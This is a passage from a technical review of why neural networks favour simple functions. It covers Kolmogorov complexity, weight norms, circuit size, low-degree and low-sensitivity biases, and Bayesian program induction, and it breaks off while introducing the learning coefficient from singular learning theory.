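$$\min_{\theta\,:\,f_\theta = f} \frac{\lVert\theta\rVert_p^p}{\delta^p} \;\sim\; \frac{K(f)}{\log_2 K(f)},$$

where $\sim$ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as $K(f)$ grows. Here $\lVert\theta\rVert_p^p$ is the sum of $|\theta_i|^p$ over all the weights, and $p = 2$ gives the squared norm that weight decay usually penalises. If every non-zero weight is $\delta$ or $-\delta$, the left side is simply the number of non-zero weights.

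The proof translates networks into programs and programs into networks. The first translation starts with a network that computes $f$ and has $n$ non-zero weights. A unit with no non-zero incoming weights does nothing and can be deleted, which leaves at most about $n$ units. Recording which unit each non-zero weight comes from therefore takes $\log_2 n$ bits per weight, and recording its destination and value adds only a constant number of bits. Together with a fixed program that simulates any such network, this list of weights is a program for $f$ of roughly $n \log_2 n$ bits. The shortest program for $f$ can't be longer than this, so $n$ must be at least about $K(f)/\log_2 K(f)$.

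The second translation has to fit a program into equally few weights, so Musat stores the information in the positions of the non-zero weights. Storing one bit per weight would take far too many. An 8 × 8 matrix with a single non-zero entry can have that entry in any of 64 places, so one weight stores six bits. In general, a $b \times b$ matrix with $k$ non-zero entries can store $\log_2\binom{b^2}{k}$ bits. The network keeps one pointer for the row and another for the column, reads one entry of the matrix on each pass through the loop, and copies it into its context. When it reaches the end, a fixed set of weights that simulates a universal Turing machine decodes the stored program and runs it on the input. The pointers take about $11b$ weights and the simulator takes a constant number. For long enough programs, both are small compared with $k$.

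For a program of $2^{20}$ bits, or 128 kilobytes, the formula gives $2^{20}/20$, which is about 52,000 non-zero weights. A program twice as long needs about 100,000, so the minimum norm grows almost in proportion to length. But these are leading-order figures and are far from exact at this size. With the matrix dimensions in the proof, the stored program alone would take about 387,000 weights. Choosing the dimensions to suit this program reduces the total to roughly 170,000, including the pointers but not the imitation machine. The two sides of the formula converge very slowly because the corrections shrink only logarithmically.

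Musat also shows that training with weight decay has almost the same optimum as minimising a two-part description. The training objective is the loss in bits plus $\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert_p^p$, with $\lambda\delta^p$ close to the logarithm of the length of the shortest possible total description. Each non-zero weight of size $\delta$ then adds about as many bits to the objective as it takes to write down the weight's position. As tasks become more complex, the ratio of the resulting description length to the shortest possible one approaches 1, although the two descriptions may encode different hypotheses. The shortest length isn't known in advance, but a rough guess is enough. If it is a million bits, its logarithm is about 20, and a guess of two million would give about 21.

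The norm also limits how badly a network can generalise. Let $N$ be $\lVert\theta\rVert_p^p/\delta^p$. If a network fits $m$ training examples perfectly, its error rate on new ones is, with high probability, below about $N\log_2 N/m$, ignoring a constant that Musat doesn't calculate. For $N = 1{,}000$, guaranteeing an error rate under 10% takes at least 100,000 examples. The bound doesn't depend on the total number of weights, so a network with a billion weights, nearly all of them zero, gets the same guarantee as a small one with the same $N$. A result of this kind could help explain why very large networks don't overfit.

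### What small weights do not guarantee

The theorem is about the best network of any size and doesn't involve training. No algorithm could find the network of smallest norm for every function, because such an algorithm could be used to estimate Kolmogorov complexity, which is impossible. Training didn't reliably find the most efficient circuit even for modular addition, a much easier problem.

Precision is another difficulty, because the pointers in Musat's construction use weights of size 1 while the stored program uses weights of size $\delta$. If $\delta$ is 1/1,000, a weight of 1 adds as much to the squared norm as a million stored entries. A matrix that holds $n$ bits needs at least $\sqrt{n}$ rows, and the pointers use about nine weights of size 1 per row. The pointers would add more to the squared norm than the stored program until the program reached about 80 trillion bits. A better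 construction might reduce this problem, but the current theorem gives little reason to expect the norm to track program length in networks of ordinary size and precision.

The networks in the proof are also very different from the trigonometric circuit that Nanda and colleagues found. They contain a compressed file and a machine for running it, and they may take an enormous number of steps. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't account for running time, but a transformer with a fixed number of layers can perform only a limited number of sequential steps in one pass.

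It is unclear whether the random choice of weights already favors short programs before training. Musat considers very wide looped networks whose weights are drawn independently. If the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit as the network widens, networks of small norm almost never occur. If that number stays finite, almost every network produces no output. The length prior, by contrast, gives every working program some probability. Musat leaves open whether the first case could still lead to a sensible preference among programs, and earlier experiments with non-looped networks had more positive results.

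If each function had a probability proportional to $\beta^{-N}$, where $N$ is now its minimum norm in units of $\delta^p$, the probabilities would add up to infinity for any constant $\beta$. This is because there are roughly $N^N$ functions at norm $N$, and $N^N$ eventually outgrows $\beta^N$. A small minimum norm and a short program can thus coincide at the optimum even though the corresponding priors are quite different.

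### Circuits in place of programs

For networks that don't loop, the number of operations in a circuit is a more natural measure than program length. A short program can repeat one instruction a million times, but a circuit has to contain every repetition. Finding the smallest circuit that fits some data is at least computable, although no known algorithm is much faster than trying every circuit.

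Jacot (2026), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, relates circuit size to the weights of residual networks (ResNets), in which each layer adds a correction to its input. A circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates can only approximate a function of real numbers, so Jacot asks how many gates it takes to get within an error of $\epsilon$. If this number grows like $c\,\epsilon^{-\gamma}$, the exponent $\gamma$ measures how quickly it rises as the error shrinks. With $\gamma = 3$, halving the error takes eight times as many gates.

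The results apply when $\gamma$ is greater than 2. Jacot calls this regime "harder than Monte Carlo" because halving the error of an average estimated by random sampling takes four times as many samples, which corresponds to $\gamma = 2$. Jacot derives a measure of complexity from $c$ and proves that in this regime the complexity of a sum of functions is at most a constant times the sum of their complexities, however many functions there are. To approximate the sum, one draws functions from it at random and computes many of them roughly and a few precisely, so that the sampling errors average out. Precise circuits are so much larger than rough ones in this regime that the extra rough circuits add little to the total size.

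This makes the set of simple functions approximately convex, so mixing two of them in any proportion gives another fairly simple function. Ordinary program synthesis lacks this property because there is no program halfway between two others. Convexity usually makes a minimum much easier to find, which might help explain how gradient descent finds solutions that exhaustive search can't. Jacot estimates from published measurements that large language models have a $\gamma$ of about 18, well inside the regime.

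On the network side, Jacot defines a complexity $R(\theta)$. In a simplified form it is

$$R_{\text{lin}}(\theta) = \sum_i |\theta_i| \,\bigl\lVert \partial f_\theta / \partial \theta_i \bigr\rVert,$$

which counts a weight more heavily the more the output depends on it. The proof needs a more complicated version, but the reasoning is similar. One can delete all but roughly $R^2/\epsilon^2$ of the connections while changing the output by at most $\epsilon$, and then translate what remains into a circuit. In the other direction, one builds a ResNet from a circuit by replacing AND with the minimum of two numbers, OR with the maximum and NOT with a change of sign.

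The two translations don't match as closely as Musat's. Going from a circuit to a ResNet and back can square the number of gates, so minimising $R$ guarantees only that the resulting circuit has no more gates than the square of the minimum. If 1,000 gates are enough, the guarantee allows a million. Jacot suspects that the worst cases involve circuits with very irregular intermediate results, and finds a much smaller gap for functions composed of smooth steps. $R$ also penalises functions that change abruptly. A function that jumps from 0 to 1 needs very few gates, but a ResNet's output is continuous, so no ResNet can match the function closely on both sides of the jump.

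Jacot hopes eventually to prove that gradient descent finds an approximately smallest circuit, but hasn't done so. Ordinary weight decay penalises a different quantity from $R$. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) note that it isn't clear whether practical training methods minimise Jacot's norm.

### Short in which language?

Both theorems take a measure of simplicity as given. But Kolmogorov complexity depends on the choice of universal machine, and circuit size depends on the choice of gates. In the three-bit problem, parity and three-way OR each needed five nodes when the grammar included XOR, but parity needed about 22 when it didn't.

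A universal language reduces this difference because it allows definitions. A program can define XOR once, using eight nodes, and then refer to it by name. Parity of ten bits takes 19 nodes with XOR built in and about 27 with the definition. In the grammar of AND, OR and NOT, which has no definitions, replacing each XOR in a chain of ten variables gives 3,578 nodes. The invariance theorem generalises this. Any universal machine can run another's programs through an interpreter, so an object's complexities on the two machines differ by at most the length of an interpreter, which does not depend on the object.

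That constant is negligible for a long sequence but decisive for a small problem. In the three-bit problem, having to define XOR adds eight nodes to parity and none to three-way OR. If each node takes one bit, the previously neutral length prior now favours OR by 256 to 1. Both functions fit the four examples, so the examples can't shift these odds, and the choice of language determines which prediction for 110 carries more weight.

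Sterkenburg argues that the problem is more basic, because the claim that a learner has a simplicity bias is empty until someone specifies the measure of simplicity. For any string, one can design a universal machine that prints it when given a very short program. Any probability distribution also corresponds to a description method that gives an outcome of probability $q$ a code of about $\log_2(1/q)$ bits. Every predictor therefore favors outcomes that are simple under some description method, even a predictor that is certain of parity.

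Sterkenburg also doubts that Solomonoff induction works because it prefers short programs. The proof of the guarantee uses only the fact that every predictor has a positive weight, so the guarantee would still hold, with different constants, if the weights were shuffled among the programs. Some preference is unavoidable, since infinitely many positive weights can add up to at most 1 only if nearly all of them are tiny, but this doesn't determine which programs should get the larger weights.

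The norm of a network's weights depends on its units in much the same way. The small network for the three-bit problem had three units, all based on $s$, the number of ones in the input. Among the weights that fit the four examples exactly, the smallest squared norm is 1 for three-way OR and about 3.5 for parity. Adding a fourth unit that outputs 1 when $s$ is odd and 0 when it is even lowers these values to 0.5 for OR and about 0.58 for parity, so the norm for OR is still smaller, but only slightly. Adding the unit has nearly the same effect as adding XOR to the grammar.

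Musat's theorem avoids this dependence only because it applies in the limit as $K(f)$ goes to infinity, where a constant no longer matters. For the same reason, it cannot be used to predict which of the sixteen functions a network would choose in the three-bit problem.

### Length relative to what a learner already has

Ebtekar and colleagues show that choosing a language because it has worked well in the past requires a bias of its own. If each past task is treated as one example and the next task as the unseen input, choosing the language is itself a learning problem. The counting argument from the three-bit problem then applies again, so without a starting bias, past tasks support every possible next task equally well.

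Ebtekar and colleagues accept that any prior can count as a preference for simplicity, and they give up on an absolute measure of it. They ask how long a program has to be for a learner that can already look things up. The full text of *Hamlet* is long, a compressed file of it is shorter, and a command that downloads the play is shorter still. For someone who knows the play by heart, the title is enough. They call everything that a learner has access to its information vantage point. In their mathematics, this is a second input tape $q$ that every program can read, and they measure program length on a machine with that tape.

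Ebtekar and colleagues give an example in arithmetic modulo 19. Someone observes that $f(4) = 4$, $f(8) = 8$ and $f(11) = 11$ and has to guess $f(0)$. The function $f(x) = x$ fits and gives 0, while $x^3 - 4x^2 - 6x + 9$ fits and gives 9. Both belong to families of 361 functions, so family size gives no reason to prefer either. But a learner could easily have proposed $f(x) = x$ after the first observation. Ebtekar and colleagues built the cubic from all three observations, and singling it out beforehand would have taken as much information as the observations contain.

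They then prove a stronger version of Solomonoff's guarantee. Relative to a vantage point $q$, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of a rival predictor by at most a constant plus the information about the data that the rival contains and $q$ doesn't. The original bound grows with the length of the rival's code, so a billion irrelevant random bits in that code make the bound useless. Those bits don't affect the new bound. A rival can do much better than the mixture only if it already contains information about the data that $q$ lacks, and no short program can create such information.

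On this view, both lengths for parity in the three-bit problem are correct. Parity has a short description for an engineer who has XOR gates and a longer one for an engineer who has only AND, OR and NOT. Which description is available to a particular learner is at least partly a factual question, which makes it a better question than which language is simplest in itself.

Some choice remains despite this reply, because the arrangement of the information matters as well as its content. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that a library containing every possible book is no help unless the librarian has put some books where they are easy to find, because directions to a given book would otherwise be as long as the book. Their guarantee compares the mixture only with other predictors, so it can't ensure that any of them predicts well. The mixture also remains impossible to compute.

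For neural networks, the hard part is specifying $q$. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest using common computing operations for an untrained network, and the training data or the weights for a pretrained one. They also see evidence that leading AI systems roughly approximate Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg objects to such claims because any computable method counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction on a suitably chosen universal machine. Meeting this objection would require fixing the machine and the contents of $q$ before looking at what a network does. In the three-bit problem, this would mean deciding in advance whether XOR is among the operations the network already has.

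## Which fitting functions trained networks prefer

One can measure which functions a network computes most readily instead of choosing a programming language by argument. The simplest experiment is to draw all the network's weights at random many times and count how often each function appears. Random coin flips are more likely to produce a given short program than a given long one, so the functions that random weights produce most often are a rough counterpart of the functions with short programs.

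### Drawing weights at random

Valle Pérez and colleagues did this with a network that had seven input bits, two hidden layers of 40 units and one output bit. Seven bits give 128 inputs and $2^{128}$ (about $3 \times 10^{38}$) functions, and the network can compute almost all of them. If they were all equally likely, ten billion draws would almost certainly not produce the same function twice.

In fact, a few functions came up again and again. The function in place $r$ of the ranking had a probability close to

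$$P(r) = \frac{1}{128 \ln 2 \cdot r},$$

which is about 1% for the most common function and 0.1% for the tenth. If this curve continues to the last function, the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is extrapolation, because ten billion draws can't measure a probability far below one in ten billion.

To find out whether the common functions are simple, they wrote each function as a string of its 128 outputs, in numerical order of the inputs, and measured how well the string compresses. The Lempel-Ziv method cuts the string into words, each of which copies earlier text for as long as possible and then adds one new symbol. A repetitive string needs few words. The complexity is

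$$K_{LZ} = \log_2(128)\cdot\frac{N_{\rightarrow} + N_{\leftarrow}}{2},$$

where the two counts are the numbers of words when reading forwards and backwards. The function that outputs its last input bit gives the string 0101…, which takes three words in either direction, so its complexity is 21. Constant functions get a complexity of 7 by definition.

All the functions with high probability had low complexity. The pattern was similar when Valle Pérez and colleagues measured complexity by the size of a minimised Boolean formula, or by how often changing an input bit changes the output. It also matches a general bound,

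$$P(f) \le 2^{-a K(f) + b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the network but not on the function. The bound rules out functions that are both complex and common. It doesn't prove that a given network has any bias, only what form the bias takes if there is one.

### Weakening the bias

Networks might prefer simple functions but generalise for some other reason. Testing this requires changing the preference and seeing whether generalisation changes too. This is difficult with ordinary units because the scale of the weights barely affects their bias towards simple functions. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) instead used tanh units, whose output rises smoothly from −1 to 1, in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*. In a deep network of these units, larger random weights weaken the bias.

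In one experiment, networks with ten hidden layers were trained on 64 of the 128 possible inputs and tested on the other 64. About $2 \times 10^{19}$ functions fit the 64 training examples, and one picked at random gets half of the remaining inputs wrong on average. When the starting weights had a standard deviation of 1, the networks generalised well to simple target functions, and the function they learned most often was typically simpler than the target. With a standard deviation of 8, they did much worse on simple targets and typically learned functions that were too complex. Both kinds of network did badly on very complex targets.

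Surprisingly, the networks with large weights still had an enormous bias. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions were about $10^{25}$ times more likely than the average function. This wasn't enough because the number of functions with complexity $K$ grows roughly like $2^K$. If each has a probability proportional to $2^{-\alpha K}$, then together they have a probability proportional to

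$$2^K \cdot 2^{-\alpha K} = 2^{(1-\alpha)K}.$$

With $\alpha = 1$ the two effects cancel, and every level of complexity is about equally likely. With $\alpha = 0.9$, each function that is 100 bits more complex is $2^{90}$ times less likely, but there are so many more of them that together they are about a thousand times more likely than the simpler functions. The networks with small weights were close to $\alpha = 1$, the rate at which Solomonoff's weighting penalises extra bits.

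Mingard and colleagues also discarded every trained network whose function exceeded a chosen limit on complexity. Raising this limit above the target's complexity steadily increased the error of a learner that picked fitting functions at random, but hardly affected the networks with small weights. Similarly, a larger grammar did less harm to synthesisers that tried simple programs first.

An earlier version of the work, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), proves that the bias of tanh networks vanishes in the limit of infinite width, depth and weight scale. On photographs and handwritten digits, error likewise rose with the scale of the starting weights and with depth. Since larger starting weights also change how training proceeds, these experiments don't show that the bias of random weights causes the whole effect. A further question is whether gradient descent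 finds each function with the same probability as random weights produce it.

### The choice of units

Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, made the same kind of measurement on many architectures and found that networks are not inherently biased toward simple functions. With ordinary units or similar ones, random weights almost always gave smooth, compressible functions. With tanh, sine or Gaussian units, complexity rose steeply with depth and with the size of the weights. Connections that skip a layer reduced complexity, and multiplying internal signals together, as attention does, increased it.

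The number of units per layer had no effect. This fits the suggestion that widening a network does less harm than enlarging a grammar because widening adds no new kind of operation.

Teney and colleagues then trained networks on a task whose label depended on the remainder of a sum. Networks with ordinary units generalised when the divisor was 10. With divisors of 7 and 4, where the label changes more often as the sum grows, they could fit the training data perfectly but failed on new inputs. Some networks with other units generalised in all three cases, once the researchers had tuned the scale of the signals entering the units. Changing the units therefore has much the same effect as adding XOR to a grammar. However, more complexity isn't always better, since a network built to have no preference among frequencies was practically useless.

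Transformers' bias seems to come from the same components. Teney and colleagues generated text from GPT-2 with random weights, and it was fairly repetitive. It was less repetitive when they replaced the model's units with sine or tanh units.

In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used an outer training loop to learn an activation function for each dataset. For image classification, starting from an ordinary activation function led to one that closely resembles another already in wide use, and accuracy hardly improved. On 16 tabular datasets, where ordinary networks usually lose to decision trees, the learned functions closed the gap. They also removed the delay before generalisation on arithmetic tasks that produce grokking. The usual bias towards simple functions suits images well, perhaps because researchers developed their network designs on images,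 but it is a poor default for data in which a small change of input often changes the answer.

### Predicting when a network changes its mind

The two-part description gives a more specific prediction, because the cost of the data grows with the number of examples and the cost of the hypothesis doesn't. A learner that minimises the total should start with a cheap, inaccurate rule and move to an expensive, accurate one when there are enough examples to pay for it. If the better rule costs $\Delta L$ more bits and saves $\Delta \ell$ bits per example, the switch comes at

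$$N^* = \frac{\Delta L}{\Delta \ell}.$$

In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) tested simplicity bias on a version of Colored MNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits, where the network has to decide whether a digit is at least 5. In one experiment the digit's shape always gave the right answer, while its colour gave it in 75% of images. Encoding the labels using colour takes 0.81 bits per image. If a perfect digit reader took 1,000 more bits to describe than a colour rule, the switch from colour to shape would therefore come at about 1,230 images, where the total description lengths are equal.

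In another experiment, more data eventually made networks rely less on the digit. The researchers flipped 15% of the labels and added a column of pixels containing one of 100 patterns. Colour alone was useless, but a network that memorised the patterns could combine them with colour to predict every label, including the flipped ones. Networks relied on the digit most at intermediate amounts of data, then switched to the patterns. Memorised patterns would not help in a new setting with different patterns, so a network trained on less data could do better there.

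Marty and colleagues varied the reliability of the features and the number of patterns. For each version, they predicted the dataset size at which the switch would occur and compared it with the size at which trained networks began to depend more on the new feature. The predicted and observed sizes had a correlation of 0.976 and were also close in value, which a high correlation doesn't guarantee. However, the networks changed gradually, while the theory predicts a sudden switch.

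The impressive agreement depends on how Marty and colleagues measured the length of a rule. They didn't write a program for recognising digits and count its bits. They trained networks on images in which only one feature was informative, and added up how much worse the networks did along the way than at the end:

$$L \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N} \bigl(\ell_i - \ell_{\text{final},i}\bigr).$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss in bits on example $i$ for a network trained on the examples before it, and $\ell_{\text{final},i}$ is the fully trained network's loss on the same example. If the excess loss is one bit for each of the first 500 examples and zero afterwards, the rule is 500 bits long. This is a valid code length because a receiver who runs the same training procedure can reconstruct the network from the encoded labels, but it counts a rule as short when this particular network learns it quickly.

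The test is partly circular as evidence that networks prefer simple rules. If a network needs 10,000 examples to learn the patterns when nothing else is informative, it is unlikely to rely on them after 1,000 examples when the digit is also informative. A network of sine units might learn a complicated periodic rule quickly, and the theory would then count that rule as short and predict that the network uses it. The theory's predictions could therefore be correct for networks with almost any bias.

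It isn't circular as a prediction about networks, because the lengths come from separate training runs with one informative feature, and they need not trade off against accuracy bit for bit when features compete. The number of patterns is also an independent measure of complexity, since a longer list takes more bits to write down in any reasonable language. Under the theory, a longer list should delay the switch, which can be predicted without training a network.

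A cleaner test would measure a network's preference before it sees any data. The 2024 study by Teney and colleagues came close to this, using images of digits beside a band of colour. Architectures that gave the most compressible functions with random weights relied on the colour, while those with a moderate bias towards compressible functions did best on the digit.

### Low degree

Program length left eight functions tied in the three-bit problem. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2023) proposes a rule that breaks the tie. Any function of bits can be written in exactly one way as a sum of products of its inputs, each with a coefficient. The function's degree is the largest number of different inputs in any one product. Among the functions that fit, the rule picks the one with the least weight on the products with the most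 inputs, then on those with one fewer, and so on.

In the three-bit problem, the sum $x_1 + x_2 + x_3$ fits all four examples and has degree 1. It is the only function of degree 1 that fits, because the four examples determine all four coefficients of such a function. With a threshold of one half, the sum gives three-way OR, as it did when the small network with three adjustable weights started from zero.

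The threshold matters more than it may seem. Suppose we applied the rule only to the sixteen functions that output exactly 0 or 1. Three-way OR and parity both have degree 3. The only one of the sixteen with a lower degree is

$$x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - x_1x_2 - x_1x_3 - x_2x_3,$$

which outputs 1 unless all three inputs are equal. It isn't even among the eight functions with the smallest programs. The rule predicts OR only because a network can output numbers such as 2 and 3 on inputs it has never seen.

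Abbe and colleagues tested the rule on transformers with 15 input bits, written as 1 and −1. One target was the product $x_0 x_1$, and no training example had both of these bits equal to −1. On all other inputs, $x_0 + x_1 - 1$ gives the same values as the product, and the transformer learned something very close to this sum. When both bits are −1, the sum is −3, while the correct answer is 1.

Another of their targets separates degree from program length more clearly. Arrange the 15 bits in a circle, multiply every three neighbours together and add up the 15 products. A short loop can do this. The training data left out inputs in which the first three bits are all −1, and on the remaining inputs

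$$x_0x_1x_2 = 1 - (x_0 + x_1 + x_2) + (x_0x_1 + x_0x_2 + x_1x_2).$$

The transformer replaced the first product with roughly this expression and kept the other 14. Written as a program, this is the loop plus a special case, so it is longer than the loop alone. A synthesiser that favours short programs would have correctly kept the loop.

Abbe and colleagues explain the preference mathematically for a simpler model, in which the units have fixed random weights and training adjusts only how their outputs are combined. A product of many inputs makes up very little of a random unit's output. With $d$ input bits, expressing a product of $k$ inputs requires a squared weight norm of at least order $d^k$. For 100 bits, a product of three inputs may therefore need 10,000 times the squared norm of a single input. Starting from zero weights, gradient descent finds the solution of smallest norm, which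 has nearly the lowest possible degree when $d$ is large. The result depends on the type of unit, since units that square their input give single inputs no advantage over pairs, and for ordinary units the preference is weaker. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) extends the reasoning to transformers, where functions of higher degree need larger weights and make the loss more sharply curved.

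The four examples in the three-bit problem are all the inputs with at most one 1. Abbe and colleagues study the general case, in which a network learns parity from inputs with at most $r$ flipped bits. A function of degree at most $r$ always fits such data, so the rule predicts that the network will learn this function instead of parity. As they lowered $r$ when training on 15-bit parity, the network put less weight on the full product and more on smaller products. This is a second explanation for why networks fail to extend parity, and it doesn't rely on what C-RASP can express.

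However, trained networks don't always learn the fitting function of lowest degree. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues where the last five of 20 bits were always 1, the lowest-degree function ignored those bits, but the transformer didn't. Abbe and colleagues worked mostly with functions of a few bits and with transformers that read the whole input at once, and they report that the preference for low degree can weaken under other conditions. *Making Transformers Logical* (2026) uses four of their tasks to examine whether transformers learn the lowest-degree function or keep the target's higher-order products.

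Degree can be seen as program length in an unusual language. *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2025) treats each product of $k$ inputs as a piece of code of length $k$. A function's degree is the length of its longest piece, so adding shorter pieces doesn't raise it. The special case in the circular sum therefore didn't make the function more complex for the transformer, although it would have for a synthesiser.

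### Low sensitivity

The sensitivity of a function on a given input is the number of bits that would change the output if flipped. Averaged over all inputs, it also separates the eight functions with five-node programs:

| Program with five nodes | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Three-way OR | 0.75 |
| XOR of two variables, then OR with the third (three functions) | 1.5 |
| OR of two variables, then XOR with the third (three functions) | 2 |
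| Parity | 3 |

Three-way OR has the lowest average sensitivity of the sixteen functions that fit the data. Picking out OR by sensitivity doesn't require considering outputs of 2 or 3, as picking it out by degree does.

Parity is simple by program length but not by sensitivity. A very short rule generates its table of outputs: start with 0 and repeatedly append the opposite of everything so far, which gives 01, 0110, 01101001 and so on. Yet its sensitivity is as high as possible, because flipping any single bit of any input changes the output.

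Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, show that even average sensitivity is too crude to predict which functions transformers learn. Besides parity, they compare a function that returns the first bit with majority, which returns 1 if most bits are 1. On 101 bits, the first-bit function has an average sensitivity of 1, and majority has one of about 8. The first-bit function also has one of the shortest possible programs. Yet the transformers learned majority reliably, while the theory rules out the first-bit function on long enough inputs.

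They explain this by the number of inputs on which flipping any single bit leaves the output unchanged. For majority on 101 bits, about 84% of inputs have this property, because the majority leads by more than one bit. For parity and the first-bit function, none do. Kövér and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely has many inputs of low sensitivity once the inputs are long enough. The weights that compute a function with too few insensitive inputs at every length, and with a fixed margin of confidence, form a set of zero volume. Attention takes averages, so a function that depends on one bit among thousands would plausibly be hard to express.

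Training may be able to approach a function even if it occupies zero volume. For example, gradient descent finds the smallest-norm solution of a linear model, which is a single point with zero volume. But Kövér and colleagues observed that the bias towards low sensitivity persisted after training. They suspect, but haven't proved, that the majority function occupies a region of positive volume.

### Counting a's and b's

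All these preferences concern functions that networks reach fairly easily. A preference for short descriptions would give the right answer for the language $a^n b^n$ (some number of a's followed by equally many b's), but ordinary training doesn't. A small recurrent network, which reads one symbol at a time, can handle this language exactly by adding one to a counter for each a, subtracting one for each b, and predicting the end when the counter reaches zero.

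Nur Lan, Emmanuel Chemla and Roni Katzir showed in 2024 that this exact network is not an optimum of the usual training objectives, even with penalties on weight size. It is an optimum if the objective is the length of the network's description plus the length of the data given the network. Abudy and colleagues reported in 2025 that training on the usual objectives moves a network away from an exact solution even when it starts there. Better search would not solve this problem, because a different network scores better on those objectives.

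Suppose, for example, that after each a, the string continues with another a with probability 0.7 and otherwise switches to b. A thousand such strings contain about 3,300 of these choices, and the exact network needs about 2,900 bits to encode them. By chance, the training strings will switch slightly more than 30% of the time after some numbers of a's and slightly less after others, and none will have many more than 20 a's. A network that learns a separate probability for each of the first 20 positions can encode the choices in roughly 15 fewer bits, so it has lower cross-entropy than the exact network. But if each probability takes five bits to write down, the 20 probabilities add 100 bits, and the exact network does better on the description-length objective.

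Weight decay penalizes the squared size of the weights, not the number of bits needed to specify them. A counter may need a few large weights to make sharp decisions. A weight of 127 adds 16,129 to the squared norm, although it takes only seven bits to write in binary. Small deviations from whole numbers take many bits to specify but barely change the norm. If the counter subtracts 0.99 for each b instead of 1, it is off by only 0.2 after 20 a's and 20 b's, which may barely raise the training loss. After 100 of each, it is off by 1, and the network may predict the end of the string in the wrong place.

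With ordinary weights, the network with the smallest norm may not have the shortest description. Musat's theorem avoids this difference by restricting the weights to a fixed grid of values. Description length is much harder to minimise than the norm because it changes in jumps, as the number of non-zero weights does.

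## Bayesian program induction and gradient descent as a sampler

A learner that returns one solution depends heavily on its measure of simplicity, because a small change in the measure can change which solution it returns. A Bayesian learner instead keeps every hypothesis that could be right and predicts by a weighted vote among them. Some program synthesisers work this way, and some researchers think that training a network by gradient descent approximates the same procedure.

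### Predicting with every program at once

Bayesian program induction starts from a prior $P(p)$, the weight of each program before any data. The likelihood $P(y_i \mid x_i, p)$ is the probability that program $p$ gives to the correct output of example $i$. For a deterministic program, this is 1 if the program reproduces the example and 0 if it doesn't. Given the examples $D$, the prediction for a new input $x$ is

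$$P(y \mid x, D) = \frac{\sum_p P(p)\,\prod_i P(y_i \mid x_i, p)\; P(y \mid x, p)}{\sum_p P(p)\,\prod_i P(y_i \mid x_i, p)} .$$

Solomonoff induction has the same form, with every computable predictor in the sum. Practical systems use a much smaller language.

In 2008, Noah Goodman and colleagues used this scheme to model how people learn categories. Their hypotheses are logical rules about an object's features. A rule's prior is the probability of generating it by randomly expanding a grammar, so rules that take many choices to write usually get little weight. Misclassifying $Q$ examples multiplies a rule's weight by $e^{-bQ}$. With $b = 3$, each error cuts the weight to about a twentieth of its previous value. Each rule classifies an object only as in or out of the category, but the weighted average over rules gives graded predictions. These closely matched the proportions of people who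 put new objects in each category in a classic experiment.

Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum applied the idea to handwritten characters in 2015. Their model represents each character as a program that draws it. The program builds strokes from smaller pen movements and specifies where each stroke starts in relation to earlier ones. Running it twice gives two slightly different drawings, as when a person writes the same letter twice. The model can't sum over all drawing programs, so it searches for a handful of likely ones. In the main test, it was given one example of each of 20 characters from an unfamiliar alphabet and had to match a new drawing to one of them. Its error rate was 3.3%, compared with 4.5% for people and 8.0% for the best neural network in the comparison. The model had learned its prior from 30 other alphabets, which is a large part of why one example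 was enough. In 2017, Pranav Shyam and colleagues reported a lower error rate, 1.5%, for a neural network that compares two images by alternating between them.

### Weight from having many copies

In the three-bit problem, twelve programs tie for the smallest if we ignore the order of the two sides of an operation. For a process that writes programs at random, however, $x_1$ OR $x_2$ and $x_2$ OR $x_1$ are different texts. Each program contains two operations, and each operation can be written in two orders, so there are $12 \times 4 = 48$ texts. Of these, 12 compute three-way OR, 12 compute parity, and 4 compute each of the other six functions.

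Suppose the prior gives all 48 programs equal weight and longer programs negligible weight. Of the 48, 24 output 1 on input 110, so the predicted probability of a 1 is 1/2. On 111, 36 output 1, so the probability is 3/4. If the user then reveals that 110 gives 1, 24 programs remain. Half of them compute OR, and the probability of a 1 on 111 rises to 5/6.

OR and parity start with three times the weight of the other functions, although all eight have programs of the same size. Each can be written as three different programs, because any two of the variables can be combined first. A function with many programs gets more weight even if the prior gives every program the same weight.

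Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, derives the preference for short programs from the same effect. Suppose every program is exactly 100 bits long and all are equally likely. A program that needs only 20 of its bits can have anything in the other 80, so it has $2^{80}$ copies. One that needs 30 bits has $2^{70}$. The first is therefore 1,024 times more likely, as it would be under Solomonoff's weighting, even though the prior here is uniform.

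Settings of a network's weights can act as these copies. In the small network for the three-bit problem, an exact fit to the four examples requires $a = 1$ and leaves $b$ and $c$ free. With a normal prior on $b$ and $c$ (mean 0, standard deviation 1), three-way OR gets about 86% of the posterior and parity about 0.9%. The predicted probability of a 1 is 93% on input 110 and 87% on 111. The programs gave OR and parity equal weight, but under the network OR is almost 100 times as probable as parity. Both learners count the descriptions that fit, and their results differ because their languages describe the same functions in different numbers of ways.

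### The learning coefficient

Nobody can calculate these proportions exactly for a large network. Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, approximates them when there is plenty of data. For the region around a solution $w^*$, define the free energy $F$ as minus the logarithm of the region's total weight in the posterior, before normalising. A lower free energy therefore means more weight. With $n$ examples,

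$$F \approx n\,L(w^*) + \lambda \log n ,$$

where $L$ is the average loss per example, measured with natural logarithms, and $\lambda$ is called the learning coefficient.

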